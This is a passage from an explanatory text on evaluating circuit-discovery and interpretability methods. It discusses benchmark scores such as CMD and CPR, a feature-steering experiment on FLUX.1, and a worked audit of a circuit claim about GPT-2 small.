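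To avoid depending on one circuit size, the benchmark measures faithfulness f for circuits that keep from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. It then calculates two scores:

- **CPR**, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of f against size. Higher is better, and f can exceed 1 if a circuit favours the right answer more than the full model does.
- **CMD**, the circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and f = 1. Zero means that circuits of every size match the full model.

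The table shows CMD for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. The last column uses a small model with a planted circuit, like those in InterpBench, and measures how well each method separates the circuit's edges from the others. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Search method | CMD (low is good) | Finding the planted circuit (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.28 |
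| EAP, activations from another prompt | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP, mean activations | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |

The benchmark tests every circuit by patching in activations from another prompt. Searches that did the same had much lower CMD, which Mueller and colleagues say they expected, partly because those searches resemble the test more closely. The advantage disappears when searches are scored against the planted circuit. Patching each edge gave the best CMD and the worst result on the planted circuit, though Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this slow method, which may have hurt it. One planted circuit isn't enough to show which search is best, but the result suggests that CMD partly reflects whether a search uses the same operation as the test.

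CMD also depends little on small circuits. Half of the area comes from circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges, and only a tenth from circuits with 10% or fewer. If a method's circuits recover nothing until they contain half the edges, and faithfulness then rises steadily to 1, its CMD is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, the same as the random scores in the table. If its circuits fail completely with up to 2% of the edges but are perfect with 5% or more, its CMD is about 0.03. A score of 0.03 therefore doesn't establish that a method can find a small circuit.

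Later results have improved on these baselines, often by hundredths. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the private test sets. One entry resampled the training prompts and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign, which makes selection depend somewhat less on chance. Its CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, but 0.45 for Llama on multiple-choice questions, worse than plain EAP's 0.09. Another entry averaged four methods and raised CPR for GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. Circuits that exceed the full model by that much can't also have a CMD near zero, so the circuits that score best on CPR aren't the ones that score best on CMD.

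*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reported that RelP had the best CMD on three of five Llama tasks and the second best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) traces circuits from the geometry of the answer tokens and gets scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG. It is mildly reassuring that two such different searches do about equally well, although the final test is still patching.

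The benchmark's other track tests how well methods find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list. Distributed alignment search did best overall, but it trains its directions to maximise the same measure that the test uses. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons, and this result is more informative because Mueller and colleagues selected both with the same kind of trained mask. In the later competition, Arad and colleagues report gains from non-linear translations of the activations, but these translations need the same caution as the flexible ones used in causal abstraction.

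### Does the explanation help with a task?

A method can be tested by its usefulness, which people can judge without looking inside the model. When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX.1 often draws a red one. Mazur and colleagues tried to correct this by suppressing an internal feature for red along with three companion features, and compared different methods of choosing the companions. An annotator who didn't know which method had produced an image judged whether it had the requested colour and still showed the object. Each row covers 240 images, from 8 prompts with 30 random seeds each.

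| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Plus three that are most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Plus three that tend to be active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The fourth row is the important comparison because it uses the same number of features but no graph. The graph produced the right colour 5.4 points more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. It destroyed fewer objects, and 30 of the 33 it did destroy came from one prompt, a blue strawberry. On another version of FLUX and on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where a vision-language model judged the results, the graph led by about 19 and 24 points respectively on images that had shown the wrong colour.

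This is good evidence that the graph is useful for choosing features for this purpose. It is weaker evidence that the graph describes how the model normally picks a colour, because the researchers pushed the features strongly in the opposite direction rather than just switching them off. Three of the eight prompts also came from the experiment for which they had originally chosen the graph's features.

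### An audit of one claim

In an invented example, a researcher claims that GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by copying the name that occurs only once, and that 325 edges, about 1% of the model's total, perform this computation. The researcher found the edges with EAP on 500 prompts, replacing the second "John" with "Sally" to make the corrupted prompts. Resample ablation on the same prompts gave a faithfulness of 90%, measured by the logit difference.

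| What search and test share | What this could fake | One change that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the same 500 prompts | A high score for edges that were partly lucky | Score the circuit once on 500 new prompts |
| Prompt template: the answer is always the first name | Success by a circuit that copies the first name | Put the names in the other order |
| Operation: patching | An effect of mixing activations from two prompts | Use the claim to predict how the unaltered model will answer new prompts |
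| Replacement value: activations from the "Sally" prompts | A complete-looking circuit that gets the names "Mary" and "John" from outside | Use average activations from sentences with unrelated names |
| Objective: the logit difference | A match in the average margin by a circuit that misses the model's errors | Count how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model, including wrong answers |
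| Model: GPT-2 small, whose true circuit is unknown | Success by a search that finds a high-scoring circuit whether or not it is the right one | Repeat the search on InterpBench's name model and compare the result with the planted circuit |

The researcher should make these changes one at a time, because a drop after several changes would be hard to explain. If the score falls from 90% to 50% when the names swap places, the circuit doesn't perform the general task, though it may still describe what the model does with the original order. If the score falls with the new replacement value, the circuit may correctly describe how the model chooses between two names but omit how it identifies the available names. The researcher could then add the missing edges or narrow the claim.

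A useful prompt for testing the operation would be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary paid and John gave a drink to". Both names occur twice, so a model that copies the name that occurs once should not clearly favor either one on average across many pairs of names. This tests the description of the mechanism, not the list of edges. The researcher could check the edges without patching by seeing whether they also rank highly on scores from an ordinary run, like those of Chen, Plaat and van Stein.

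The last row is different because the claim is about GPT-2 small, so the search and the main test should both use that model. Running the search on a planted circuit helps estimate how often the search is right, which the researcher needs to know to interpret the 90%, but it can't confirm these particular edges.

Suppose the researcher is 50% confident that the circuit is right, and that 95% of right circuits and 80% of wrong ones would pass the original test. Passing it raises confidence only to 54%. Suppose 90% of the right circuits that pass, and 30% of the wrong ones, would also pass with the names in the other order. Passing both tests raises confidence to 78%. Repeating the original test on another 500 prompts of the same kind would instead have left confidence near 54%, because nearly every circuit that passed the first time, right or wrong, would have passed again.
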